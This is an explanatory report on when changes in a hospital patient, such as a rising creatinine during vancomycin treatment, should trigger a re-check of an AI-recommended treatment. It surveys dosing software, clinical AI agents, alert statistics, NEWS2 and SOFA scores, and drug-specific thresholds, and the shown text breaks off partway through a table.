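# When a change in the patient should force a re-check of an AI-recommended treatment

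## AI treatment recommendations and the patient who changes

An AI recommendation is a specific clinical action, such as a drug, dose or test, that an AI system proposes for one patient, whereas a guideline gives general advice. "Vancomycin, 1 g every 12 hours, for the woman in bed 4" is a recommendation. The system bases it on her record at one moment, but her patient state, meaning everything clinically relevant about her, recorded or not, keeps changing afterwards. If her blood pressure falls or another doctor starts a second drug, a dose that suited her in the morning may harm her by evening.

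Doctors' own orders become outdated in the same way, but the doctor usually sees the patient again, and nurses and pharmacists call when something looks wrong. An AI system runs again only if something starts it. Hospitals that use these systems therefore need to decide in advance which changes in a patient require someone to re-check the recommendation. Few studies have tested such rules directly. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from laboratory medicine, trials of hospital alerts, and tests of AI systems on cases that change partway through.

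### Systems that recommend treatment

Software that calculates doses starts from a population model, a set of equations for how a drug typically spreads through the body and leaves it in people of a given age and weight. A pharmacist enters the patient's details and, once the laboratory has measured it, the concentration of the drug in her blood. The program shifts the model's typical values towards ones that would explain her measurement. This is called the Bayesian step, after Bayes' rule for revising an estimate on new evidence. The program then calculates the dose that should bring her exposure to a target. For the antibiotic vancomycin, exposure means the area under the curve of blood concentration against time. *Implementation of Pathogen Independent Model Informed Precision AUC-based Dosing of Vancomycin* (Gundlach, Surat and colleagues, 2025) describes a German university hospital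 that aims for 400 to 600 mg·h/L over 24 hours in every patient on intravenous vancomycin, which is an average concentration of about 17 to 25 mg/L.

The core of this system is a statistical model that pharmacologists specified by hand, so some people would not call it AI. The distinction hardly matters for a patient who changes, because the pharmacist still gets a dose for a particular person based on data that were current when she entered them.

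It is hard to say how many hospitals use dosing software. *Awareness, use, attitudes, and implementation challenges of Bayesian dose prediction software* (Alghanem, Downes and colleagues, 2026) surveyed members of eight professional societies. Of the 157 respondents who knew of such software, 102 used it in practice, 96 of them for vancomycin. The most common complaint was the price of the licence. Use across hospitals is probably lower, because the respondents were mostly pharmacists in academic hospitals and only 190 people completed the survey, out of a combined membership of about 5,600. *Clinical Use of Bayesian Model-Informed Precision Dosing in Routine Practice* (Alghamdi, 2026), a systematic review, found only 15 studies of routine use, 11 of them on vancomycin. Staff mainly ran the software to adjust a dose after a drug level had come back, so a new kidney result would not necessarily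 lead them to recalculate the dose before the next drug level.

Chatbot-style advisers comment on a plan that the clinician has already begun to form. A well-documented one is AI Consult, which the Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains that the record system sends the visit so far to the model each time the clinician moves on from a key field (complaint, notes, tests, diagnosis, medications). The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may click or ignore, and red as a pop-up that she must acknowledge before continuing. In one case a red alert helped a clinician spot and remove an antibiotic that the patient did not need.

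Penda first tried running the model when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it uncomfortable to take back. Penda also found that when the threshold for raising a problem was too low, it was immediately obvious that there were too many alerts, and clinicians could begin to ignore them. A pop-up that requires only an acknowledgement is easy to override, meaning to dismiss without acting on it. Clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in Penda's own study, but a later randomised trial did not prove that patients fared better, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

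American doctors can now easily get AI treatment recommendations. OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for clinicians is free to verified US medical professionals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). Hospitals can also let staff ask ChatGPT about a patient's chart in Epic, the largest vendor of electronic health records, according to TechTarget's *OpenAI launches Epic integration with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* cites a 2026 report by the publisher Elsevier, which found that 57% of physicians and 41% of nurses use AI tools at work. Those figures cover all AI tools, so the share who take treatment advice from one is presumably smaller.

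Agents can also act in the record itself. Since February 2026, the Clinical AI Agent from Oracle Health, another large records vendor, has been able to create orders during an appointment, including laboratory tests, imaging, and new and refilled prescriptions, according to Awesome Capital's news digest *Major EHR vendors expand AI tools* (2026). Epic's charting tool, released the same week, listens to the visit and drafts suggested orders. For hospital notes, at least, Oracle expects clinicians to review, edit and sign what the agent drafts, according to its own announcement.

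Hospitals are also starting to build their own agents. Epic's platform for this, Agent Factory, had early adopters in August 2026, and the company plans to release it widely in 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). The early examples in HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) do administrative work. In October, Epic extended its agents to tasks in other companies' software, according to Landi's *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (2026). The company is also considering agents for routine visits, according to Diaz's *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (2026). So in late 2026, agents that prepare orders are on the market, but most of the agents hospitals have built themselves still do paperwork.

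In January 2026 Utah started a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, an opinion article by two safety researchers, describe the supervision in such schemes as "human-on-the-loop", meaning that the AI system works alone and a doctor takes over the difficult cases. They object that the doctor hears of a difficult case only if the AI system recognises it as one, and they consider AI systems poor at detecting when they need help. Such a system could miss that a patient's kidneys have begun to fail since the last refill and renew the prescription without alerting a doctor.

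Most medical agents in the research literature will not revisit a treatment recommendation unless a person asks them to. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, scored 49 papers on medical agents, published between October 2023 and June 2025, against a list of capabilities. About 92% had no event-triggered activation, the ability to start work unprompted when, for instance, an abnormal vital sign comes in. These are research prototypes, well over a year old, and newer commercial products may do better.

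### A woman on vancomycin

In a fictional case, a woman is in hospital with a serious infection. Her usual creatinine is 0.60 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out at a fairly constant rate, so its blood level stays roughly steady and rises when the kidneys fail. At 08:00 an AI system recommends vancomycin, 1 g every 12 hours, and a nurse starts the first infusion. At 14:00 the laboratory reports a creatinine of 0.90. The next dose is due at 20:00.

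The laboratory reports 0.90 as normal because it falls within the reference interval, the range that holds the middle 95% of results from healthy people. The limits vary slightly from place to place. Mayo Clinic gives a typical range of 0.59 to 1.04 mg/dL for adult women, and a hospital laboratory's test catalogue, CRMC's *Creatinine, Serum*, gives 0.55 to 1.02. Her result is within both ranges, so it would not be flagged. The same catalogue sets the critical value, the level at which laboratories generally phone the ward, above 6.0, ten times her usual level.

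The rise matters more with vancomycin than it would with many other drugs. According to the drug's US Food and Drug Administration label, about 75% of a dose leaves the body in the urine within 24 hours. The half-life, the time in which the blood level halves, is 4 to 6 hours in people with normal kidney function and 7.5 days in people with none. In a rough calculation that treats the body as a single container, a half-life of 5 hours leaves about 19% of the morning dose at 20:00, 12 hours later. If the half-life has doubled to 10 hours, about 44% remains when the second gram is given.

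Vancomycin can also injure the kidneys, which remove it from the body, and the label lists higher blood levels among the risk factors. The label instructs doctors to stop the drug or reduce the dose in acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that they usually recognise by a rise in creatinine. It also recommends more frequent monitoring while kidney function is changing.

Withholding the dose is also risky, since a serious infection may get worse on too little antibiotic, and a single blood test can mislead. But the value is 50% above her usual level, which is a reason to review the 20:00 dose before giving it, even though nothing on the laboratory's printout indicates a need for review.

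### Triggers, re-checks and the ways they fail

A trigger is a stated change in the patient that requires a person or system to re-check the recommendation. It must be specific enough that people can tell when it has occurred, such as "creatinine 0.3 mg/dL or more above her usual value" rather than "keep an eye on the kidneys". A re-check is a fresh judgement, based on current data, of whether the recommended action is still safe and appropriate. It does not itself cancel the order, and the nurse may well give the dose as planned.

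If the woman's kidneys really are failing and nobody looks at the 0.90, the hospital has missed a trigger, meaning a change that made the recommendation unsafe but set off no re-check. A spurious alert is a trigger that fired although the recommendation was still sound. To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose a hospital tracks 1,000 doses recommended by an AI system, and for 50 of them the patient has changed enough by the time of the dose to make it unsafe.

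| | Dose no longer safe | Dose still sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fired | 40 | 95 (spurious alerts) | 135 |
| Trigger silent | 10 (missed triggers) | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that set off the trigger, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless situations in which the trigger stays silent, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that point to a real danger, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. Staff notice this last measure most because they see the 135 alerts but not the 855 quiet cases, and about seven in ten alerts are false alarms.

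The ten missed triggers are the hardest figure in the table to obtain in practice. A hospital can calculate positive predictive value from its own alert log, because a reviewer can check whether each alert was right. It cannot calculate sensitivity that way, because missed triggers leave no entry in the log. To find them, someone has to audit a sample of the doses that nobody questioned or wait for harm to appear.

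### What anyone can see, and how often

A computer can apply a trigger only to data that have reached the record, and hospital data arrive at uneven rates. Practice varies, but on an ordinary ward nurses typically measure vital signs (pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen level) every four to eight hours, while monitors in intensive care run continuously. Routine blood tests are usually done once a day, early in the morning, unless a doctor asks for more. Staff type notes when they have time, sometimes hours after the event, and the important detail may be in free text. The woman was lucky to have a 14:00 creatinine result, because on a once-a-day schedule the next one would have come the following morning, after she had received the 20:00 dose.

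There is much less monitoring at home. A patient finishing a course of intravenous vancomycin there may have blood drawn about once a week, and someone on a long-term tablet can go months between tests. In between, the record depends largely on what the patient notices and reports. Wearable devices add a little data, but a heart-rate watch does not measure creatinine. Goodman and Morgan mention that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health now tailors its answers to wearable data and medical records that users upload. Automatic refill schemes such as Utah's serve patients who have these gaps in monitoring.

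The woman's afternoon raises three questions. The first is how large a rise in creatinine should trigger a re-check, and whether a drop in blood pressure or a new drug on her chart should trigger one too. The second is what to compare a new result with. Her 0.90 is normal by the printed range but a marked rise from her usual baseline, the typical value when she is not acutely ill. It could also be compared with the recommendation-time value, the result the AI system had at 08:00, which need not equal 0.90 or her baseline. The third is how many false alarms are acceptable for each real danger caught. In the invented table, the ward accepts 95 false alarms to find 40 real dangers, a little over two for each. Whether that ratio is acceptable depends on how much harm the missed dangers do and how long each re-check takes.

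## When a recommendation stops being valid

An AI recommendation is valid for as long as the facts it rests on still hold. An order for vancomycin, 1 g every 12 hours, can be valid at 08:00 and invalid by 20:00 because the patient has changed, even if nobody has edited the order. The facts behind a recommendation fall into four groups.

- The data the system used, such as the laboratory results, vital signs and drug list it had at 08:00. A newer result can replace an old one, and a laboratory can withdraw a result, for instance because someone mislabelled the tube.
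- The absence of contraindications, which are reasons not to give a treatment to this patient. A severe allergic reaction to the first infusion would rule out the second. A new order for another drug that harms the kidneys might do so too.
- The quantities that set the dose. For vancomycin these are mainly her weight, the speed at which her kidneys clear the drug and any measured blood level.
- The goal of treatment. If the blood culture grows a bacterium that vancomycin does not kill, the dose may be safe and still do her no good. The goal also changes if she decides that she wants comfort care only.

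The groups overlap, but they help a reviewer decide which parts of a recommendation to re-check. The creatinine of 0.90 replaces earlier data and affects a quantity used to set the dose. It doesn't change the goal of treatment, because she still has the infection. The reviewer therefore needs to reconsider the amount and timing of the vancomycin, and perhaps the choice of drug, but not whether to treat her.

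Each fact that a recommendation rests on needs to allow for some variation. If the recommendation rested on one exact creatinine value, almost every new result would invalidate it. A broader fact, such as "her kidneys clear vancomycin at about their usual rate," stays true despite small fluctuations, provided that someone has decided how large a fluctuation counts as small.

### Wrong from the start, or overtaken by events

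Advice can also be bad without any change in the patient. To check for this, a reviewer can ask whether a competent clinician would have rejected the advice at 08:00 with only the information available then. If so, it was wrong from the start, and a re-check triggered only by a change in the patient may never catch it. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from urothelial cancer, which usually starts in the bladder. The 2024 European urology guideline included advice to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan, but the 2025 edition dropped it after the drug's US approval for that cancer was withdrawn. A model that still recommends the drug has outdated medical knowledge, whether or not the patient's condition changes.

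Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, applied this test systematically. They replayed 300 cases, most of them from hospital records, in stages and gave AI systems only the evidence clinicians could have had by each stage. Raters with clinical backgrounds judged a sample of the decisions on that same evidence. In the cases from a Chinese cardiology department, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential for harm. Most often the system had left out something urgent. These decisions were wrong when the systems made them, so preventing them requires a better system or a better check at the outset.

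A second experiment in the same work deals more closely with advice that becomes outdated. At a system's first error, the researchers gave it a written correction with the right action and the reason for it. This fixed the error by the next stage in 73.6% of 150 cases, against 24.8% when they only rejected the decision and told the system to reconsider. Within two stages, however, a new, unrelated unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the corrections and 19.7% of the rejections. Few of the corrections were faulty. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21.0% of the new problems after a correction and 13.0% after a rejection. The researchers take this to suggest that the systems kept applying sound corrections after the case had changed. That is an interpretation of a modest difference, and harm is hard to rate. When ten annotators judged the same 50 errors, their agreement on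 whether the potential harm was at least moderate scored 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Drift is a third kind of failure, in which a model becomes less accurate across many patients because the population, the guidelines or the way staff record things has changed. A hospital has to compare results over hundreds of cases to detect it, so one woman's rising creatinine is not evidence of drift. The model's advice for her can also be out of date by the afternoon while its average accuracy stays the same. Of the 49 medical agents that Vatsal and colleagues scored, 48 had no means of detecting or correcting drift, and the other had only partial means.

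Research on AI agents in general has the same gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by main concern. It placed 105 under behaviour and only 14 under temporal validity, which covers whether an agent stays reliable over long periods and as conditions change. One reviewer screened the papers, and the counts measure attention to a topic, not the quality of the work.

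### The argument for triggers

The case for triggers rests on five premises, some much firmer than others.

1. The facts behind a recommendation can change before staff act on it or while treatment continues. This is plainly true of an antibiotic that a patient receives twice a day for a week. It hardly matters for a single tablet that she swallows within minutes.
2. The order does not respond to the change. It stays active until someone stops it, and most AI systems run only when a person starts them. The Vatsal survey found few exceptions among medical agents, even though it gave partial credit for checking a data source on a schedule.
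3. Staff will not reliably notice the change unaided. This is open to dispute, because nurses and pharmacists catch a great deal. On the other side, the 0.90 reaches the ward without a flag. Chen and colleagues also cite a deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical documentation. That figure concerns bad advice in general, so it supports the premise only indirectly.
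4. Someone can name the dangerous changes in advance, and the data will show them in time. Creatinine meets both conditions fairly well. A patient who "just doesn't look right" to an experienced nurse meets neither.
5. The re-checks prevent more harm than they cause. Each one takes staff time and may delay a dose, and frequent false alarms teach people to override the real ones. Only trials can settle this premise.

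Where the fourth premise fails, a hospital has to fall back on regular review by people.

### Running the system again all the time

One objection is that hospitals needed triggers only when computing was scarce. If a model can answer in seconds, the hospital could run it every few minutes and act whenever the answer changes, without first listing which changes in the patient are dangerous.

But re-running the system without new data is no use. The woman has no new creatinine result between 08:00 and 14:00, so a system that runs every five minutes could repeat the morning's calculation about 70 times. Only the run after the 14:00 result is useful. In practice, then, running "all the time" means running whenever new data arrive, which is a very broad trigger.

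A re-run can also give a different answer when the patient has not changed. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* ran 107 cancer cases through four models, four times each. On average, 12.8% of Gemini 3 Pro's repeat recommendations differed from its first, compared with 30.2% for GPT-4o. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, three runs agreed completely in 61 of 90 case-guideline combinations. Settings that should make a model deterministic do not always prevent this. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) cites earlier work that traced part of the variation to rounding, which depends on how many requests the computer processes together.

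The evidence is mixed. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested 12 models ten times on each case, and 11 of the models made the same decision every time on the typical case. That study scored either-or decisions, whereas a cancer treatment plan can differ in many details, which may explain much of the gap in consistency. All of these models are older than the best ones now on sale.

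Instability of this size still matters if a hospital re-runs a model often. If it did so hourly from 09:00 to 20:00, and each run had a 12.8% chance of differing from the morning's answer, the chance of at least one change in the 12 runs would be about 80%, even if nothing happened to the patient. This overstates the problem, because the variation probably clusters in difficult cases. But a clinician who sees the advice change at 15:00 needs to know whether the patient changed or only the output did, and a trigger tied to a fact about the patient gives her that information.

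Dosing software mostly avoids this problem, since the same inputs normally give the same dose. For vancomycin, it would be sensible to recalculate the dose automatically after every new creatinine or drug level. Someone would still have to decide how big a change in the calculated dose should interrupt a pharmacist.

### What fixed time steps do to learned treatment policies

Some treatment systems use offline reinforcement learning, which searches past records for choices that led to good outcomes to learn a policy, a rule that turns the patient's condition into a dose. Before training, researchers usually divide the records into equal time steps and average the data in each. In sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the usual step is four hours. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) traces this convention to an influential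 2018 paper.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined the effect of the averaging on the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. When staff changed the insulin after a high or low glucose reading, the median delay was 14 minutes for high readings and 8 minutes for low ones. With the records divided into steps of one to four hours, the reading and the insulin change fell into the same step in more than 70% of these pairs. The standard method pairs each action with the readings from the previous step, so the reading that had prompted the change looked like its result.

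They then ran a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. A competent but imperfect AI policy stood in for the clinician and adjusted the insulin at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers trained three algorithms on the resulting records, both with the original timing and after converting it to steps of 10 minutes, two hours or four hours. They repeated each training 50 times and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients they had held back from training.

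The policies from four-hour steps scored up to 60% lower than those from natural timing, and all of them did worse than the stand-in clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Ten-minute steps were better than the longer ones but still clearly worse than natural timing. The researchers suspect that splitting one long decision into many short ones gives a policy more chances to go wrong, which is also a reason not to run a system as often as possible. The usual safety test, which estimates from old records how well a policy would do, overestimated some policies. On data averaged over two or four hours, it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the baseline for policies that actually matched the baseline or did worse.

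The patients were virtual, and the random timing did not depend on how sick they were, whereas real clinicians return sooner to patients who worry them. Results from real records are less clear. Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays with sepsis. Policies with one- and two-hour steps were the steadiest under one training method, but the other method showed no consistent pattern. Sun and Tang could test the policies only on past records, which they had also averaged into steps, and this kind of test gave misleading results in the simulation.

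The interval at which a hospital's AI system updates its advice may reflect a researcher's convenience more than the pace of the disease. In four hours, for example, a patient's glucose can fall dangerously low and recover, while the average for that period still looks normal.

### Three places to put the re-check

A hospital can schedule re-checks at fixed times, start one when a specified event occurs, or require one just before someone acts on the recommendation. The table applies each design to the woman on vancomycin. The scheduled review is a daily round at 08:00, and the event trigger is a creatinine at least 0.3 mg/dL above her baseline.

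| What happens | Daily review at 08:00 | Creatinine trigger | Check before the 20:00 dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine is 0.90 at 14:00 | Finds it next morning, after the dose | Fires at 14:00 | Finds it at 20:00 |
| Nobody takes blood after 08:00 | Finds the problem if the morning test shows it | Stays silent | Passes, unless it demands a recent result |
| Blood pressure collapses at 20:30, during the infusion | Too late | Stays silent; needs its own trigger | Too late |
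| At 17:00 the culture shows that vancomycin will not work | Finds it next morning | Stays silent | Finds it only if the check covers the goal |

At a fixed review, a doctor can notice a danger that nobody predicted, but a change between reviews can go unnoticed until the next one. A review every four hours would have caught the 0.90 at 16:00, but it would also mean six reviews a day for every patient, most of whom have not changed.

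An event trigger is the fastest of the three when it covers the event, and it leaves six hours to act before the next dose. It cannot respond to events it was not set up to detect. A trigger tied to the laboratory's flag would also have missed the 0.90 result.

The check before the dose catches whatever has reached the record by 20:00, if it covers the right facts. It also avoids reviews of doses that no one is about to give. But it raises the problem late, when the nurse is at the bedside and the pharmacist may have gone home. By then, the hours in which someone could have measured the vancomycin level or stopped another harmful drug have passed.

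Most hospitals would want to combine scheduled reassessment with reassessment after specific events. *OSCARinED* (Kemper, Michael and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for critically ill patients waiting in the emergency department for an intensive-care bed. Staff would reassess unstable patients every 30 to 60 minutes, stable ones at least every two to four hours, and both after any major event, such as a procedure, a handover or a change in ventilator settings. The framework is based on expert judgement and a selective reading of the literature, and nobody has yet shown that it improves outcomes.

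### A scripted test of approvals tied to facts

The most explicit design for tying an approval to the facts behind it comes from insurance. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that controls whether an AI agent can take a consequential action such as making a payout. The software stores every fact that an approval relied on. If any of those facts later changes, it cancels the permission to act, and it checks them again immediately before the action is taken. In the paper's example, an agent that may approve claims below $5,000 approves one for $4,800. A revised estimate of $7,200 arrives before payment, so the software holds the money and sends the claim to a senior reviewer.

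If a fact changes and then changes back, the old permission stays cancelled. For example, if a patient's creatinine rose and was back at 0.60 the next morning, that alone would not make the original vancomycin order valid again. That seems right, because a rise and fall within a day is new information about her kidneys.

The researchers replayed 42 cases that they had written by hand. Later changes invalidated 15 approvals. The software identified all 15, held 14 of the actions before they went out, and compensated for the one that had already taken effect. A comparison version judged each proposal only once, so it revisited none of the 15.

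The set-up nearly guarantees that contrast, because the researchers wrote the rules and the cases and built the comparison version so that it could not re-check anything. The replay tests whether the rules behave as intended, and it involves no patients and no live AI agent. Two of the four authors give e-mail addresses at a runctrl domain, apparently short for "runtime control", which suggests a commercial interest in the result. The researchers concede that a simpler check of the current facts just before the action could catch many of the same changes.

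The burden of re-checking is more informative. The software sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, against 5 for the comparison version, and it held one of the 15 harmless cases unnecessarily. Another version cancelled an approval after any change in the case, relevant or not. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, it made 74 re-checks and unnecessarily cancelled five approvals. The version that watched only the relevant facts made no re-checks and cancelled no approvals in those cases, and in the main set it caught the same 15 invalid approvals. This supports a selective list of triggers, provided that the list is complete. If the list behind the vancomycin order includes creatinine but leaves out new drugs that harm the kidneys, the software will let the dose through when another doctor prescribes such a drug.

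### Treatments under way and changes out of sight

In the one case where the software could only compensate, the facts changed after a valid action had gone out but before it had taken full effect. This is common in medicine. By 14:00 the woman has had her first gram of vancomycin, and a re-check cannot remove it from her blood. The reviewer can still order a drug level, hold or reduce the 20:00 dose, and stop other drugs that strain the kidneys. Insulin and drugs that support blood pressure often run continuously, so there is no next dose to prompt a re-check. The hospital has to set times for one, for example at each change of bag or rate. Stopping a drug is also a treatment decision with its own risks, since some drugs, including beta-blockers for the heart, can cause harm when stopped abruptly.

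The hardest changes to handle are those that have not reached the record. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) sets reporting standards for clinical AI under which researchers should distinguish when staff collect a sample, when the laboratory produces the result and when the result becomes available. For the woman, these times might be 13:00, 13:40 and 14:00. Her kidneys began to fail even earlier, since creatinine takes hours to build up in the blood after an injury. The recommendation may therefore have been invalid since mid-morning, but any check against the record before 14:00 would have passed it. Bhadane and colleagues accept the same limit, since their guarantee covers only changes that have reached the software's log.

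A hospital can narrow this gap by ordering the tests with the drug. The order might read "vancomycin, 1 g every 12 hours; creatinine at 14:00; no 20:00 dose without a creatinine less than eight hours old". A computer can then easily detect that a required result is missing, even though it cannot detect a kidney injury that nobody has measured.

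## Which changes in the patient should force a re-check

A hospital can use several changes to trigger a re-check, including a missing result, failing vital signs, new organ failure, a critical laboratory value, a new drug or diagnosis, a treatment that does not work, and a patient who changes her mind. Medical bodies have published exact criteria for some of these, though not specifically for AI recommendations. For the rest, the hospital has to write its own criteria when it accepts the recommendation.

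### Failing vital signs

The standard criterion for vital signs in Britain is NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score. A nurse gives points for seven observations: breathing rate, oxygen level, use of extra oxygen, systolic blood pressure (the upper figure), pulse, alertness and temperature. The further a value is from normal, the more points it scores, up to 3. For example, a systolic pressure of 101 to 110 mmHg scores 1, 91 to 100 scores 2, and 90 or less scores 3. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sorts the totals into levels of risk, and its companion chart, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), gives the response to each level.

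| NEWS2 score | Risk | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Routine monitoring continues |
| 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 in any one observation | Low to medium | Hourly | The nurse informs the medical team, who review the patient |
| 5–6 | Medium | Hourly | The nurse informs the medical team at once and requests an urgent assessment |
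| 7 or more | High | Continuous | Urgent or emergency assessment by a team that includes critical-care skills |

In later guidance, the Royal College of Physicians expects a clinician to assess the patient within 30 minutes of an urgent call, and a senior clinician to review her within 60 minutes if she has not improved.

Suppose the woman on vancomycin becomes unwell during the 20:00 infusion. A systolic pressure of 88 scores 3 on NEWS2 and a pulse of 115 scores 2, so her total is 5 and the nurse must call for urgent assessment. But NEWS2 would have given no warning at 14:00, because it doesn't include laboratory results. With normal vital signs she would have scored 0, for which the minimum is one set of observations every 12 hours.

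The points come from a score that researchers fitted to almost 200,000 sets of vital signs to pick out patients likely to die within a day. The responses in the table rest on expert opinion. A score of 5 means that the patient may be in danger, but it does not show which of her treatments is responsible. It is therefore a reasonable trigger for re-checking every active recommendation, but a poor way to monitor a particular drug.

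### New organ failure

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA, also uses laboratory results. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, it gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, heart and circulation, brain, and kidneys. Doctors diagnose sepsis when a patient with an infection gains 2 or more points, according to *An exploratory study evaluating the predictive capacity of the CALLY index*. That rise is the obvious criterion for new organ failure.

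The trigger would protect the woman's kidneys poorly. On the original scale, creatinine adds one point at 1.2 mg/dL and a second at 2.0. Her usual level is 0.60, so it would have to double to add any points and more than triple to set off the trigger on its own.

In 2025 an expert panel revised the score and tested the new version, SOFA-2, on more than a million patients. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* explains that the panel kept the six systems and the 0 to 4 scale but changed many thresholds, especially for the lungs, circulation and kidneys. The panel considered adding the gut and the immune system but decided against both. The new version also allows substitutes for some missing measurements, such as a fingertip oxygen reading when staff have no arterial blood sample.

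SOFA-2 was only slightly more accurate than SOFA. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites a 0.79 chance that SOFA-2 ranks a patient who died above one who survived, compared with 0.77 for SOFA. The two versions can also give the same patient different scores, and *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* reports that SOFA-2 gives a higher score in 11% of cases. A re-check trigger therefore has to specify which version it uses. If a hospital's software switches versions during a patient's stay, her score could change even though her condition has not.

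### Critical results and new entries in the record

Laboratories phone the ward when a result reaches a critical value, and each laboratory sets its own list. Most lists include a potassium level above roughly 6.0 to 6.5 mmol/L, which can stop the heart. Any critical value should prompt a re-check of every recommended treatment that could have caused it or that it makes dangerous. But critical values mark an immediate threat to life, and a drug dose usually becomes wrong well before a result reaches them.

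A new drug, allergy, diagnosis or pregnancy is an event, so the criterion for a re-check doesn't need a numeric threshold. It is harder to determine whether the event affects the recommendation.

- **Drugs.** The trigger is a start, stop or dose change of any drug that interacts with the recommended one. The antibiotic combination piperacillin-tazobactam, for example, raises the risk of kidney injury when doctors add it to vancomycin. Stopping a drug counts too. The antifungal fluconazole slows the breakdown of the blood thinner warfarin, so a warfarin dose that suited a patient on both may be too low once the fluconazole stops.
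- **Allergies.** The trigger is any recorded reaction to the drug or a close relative. A re-check may still keep the drug. Vancomycin often causes flushing and itching when it runs in too fast, and a slower infusion usually solves the problem.
- **Diagnoses and pregnancy.** The trigger is any new condition that the drug's label lists as a contraindication or a serious warning. ACE inhibitors, a common group of blood pressure drugs, can injure a fetus, and their US labels tell doctors to stop them as soon as possible once they detect a pregnancy.

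### Treatments that do not work, changed wishes and missing data

For a lack of response to trigger a re-check, someone has to state in advance what improvement the treatment should produce and by when. Many hospitals ask for a review of antibiotics after two or three days, when fever should be falling and culture results have usually arrived. Without a deadline, a computer cannot detect "no response" because there is no set time at which to check for it.

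A patient's wishes can change even when her condition does not. Any new statement about treatment should trigger a re-check, such as a refusal, a choice of comfort care only, or a do-not-resuscitate order. A do-not-resuscitate order does not rule out antibiotics, so it is a reason to ask her what else she wants. If a patient who is able to decide refuses treatment, staff must not give the dose during the re-check. These statements are often in free-text notes, where a simple rule cannot find them.

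Missing data should force a re-check when the latest measurement is older than a set limit, such as eight hours for creatinine in the vancomycin order or two hours for blood pressure.

### Why the trigger should depend on the drug

Intensive-care data suggest that if a hospital re-checked every recommendation whenever a patient met any of these criteria, it would be re-checking almost constantly. *CodeClinic* (Ossowski, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI agents built from about 46,000 stays of at least 48 hours, defines 25 findings in eight families: infection, sepsis, kidney injury, breathing support, circulatory support, neurological decline, metabolic disturbance and clotting problems. Over 90% of the stays had findings from at least one family within the first day, and about two-thirds had findings from three or more.

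The researchers wrote these findings as answers for a test, and staff would already know some of them, such as that a patient is on a ventilator. Patients on ordinary wards would have fewer of these findings. Still, if an intensive-care patient has 12 active recommendations and findings from three families appear on the first day, a general rule would require 36 re-checks, most of them for treatments that the finding does not affect.

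Re-checking whenever a patient's condition changes, rather than whenever it is abnormal, would still prompt too many re-checks. In *Vital Trace*, Qu and Färber (2026) divided 1,000 intensive-care stays into entries, starting a new one whenever a measurement changed category, such as from normal to abnormal or from stable to rising. The stays averaged 80 entries each.

Tying the trigger to the recommended treatment requires much less re-checking. If a patient takes both heparin and metformin and her platelet count halves, the heparin needs an urgent re-check but the metformin doesn't. The table lists the most important change for each of four drugs. Lisinopril, in the last row, represents the ACE inhibitors, which raise potassium.

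| Drug | Change that matters | Threshold | Source of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin (antibiotic) | The kidneys clear less of it | Creatinine up by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times the usual baseline within 7 days | International kidney guideline (KDIGO, 2012); the US label says to reduce or stop the drug in acute kidney injury |
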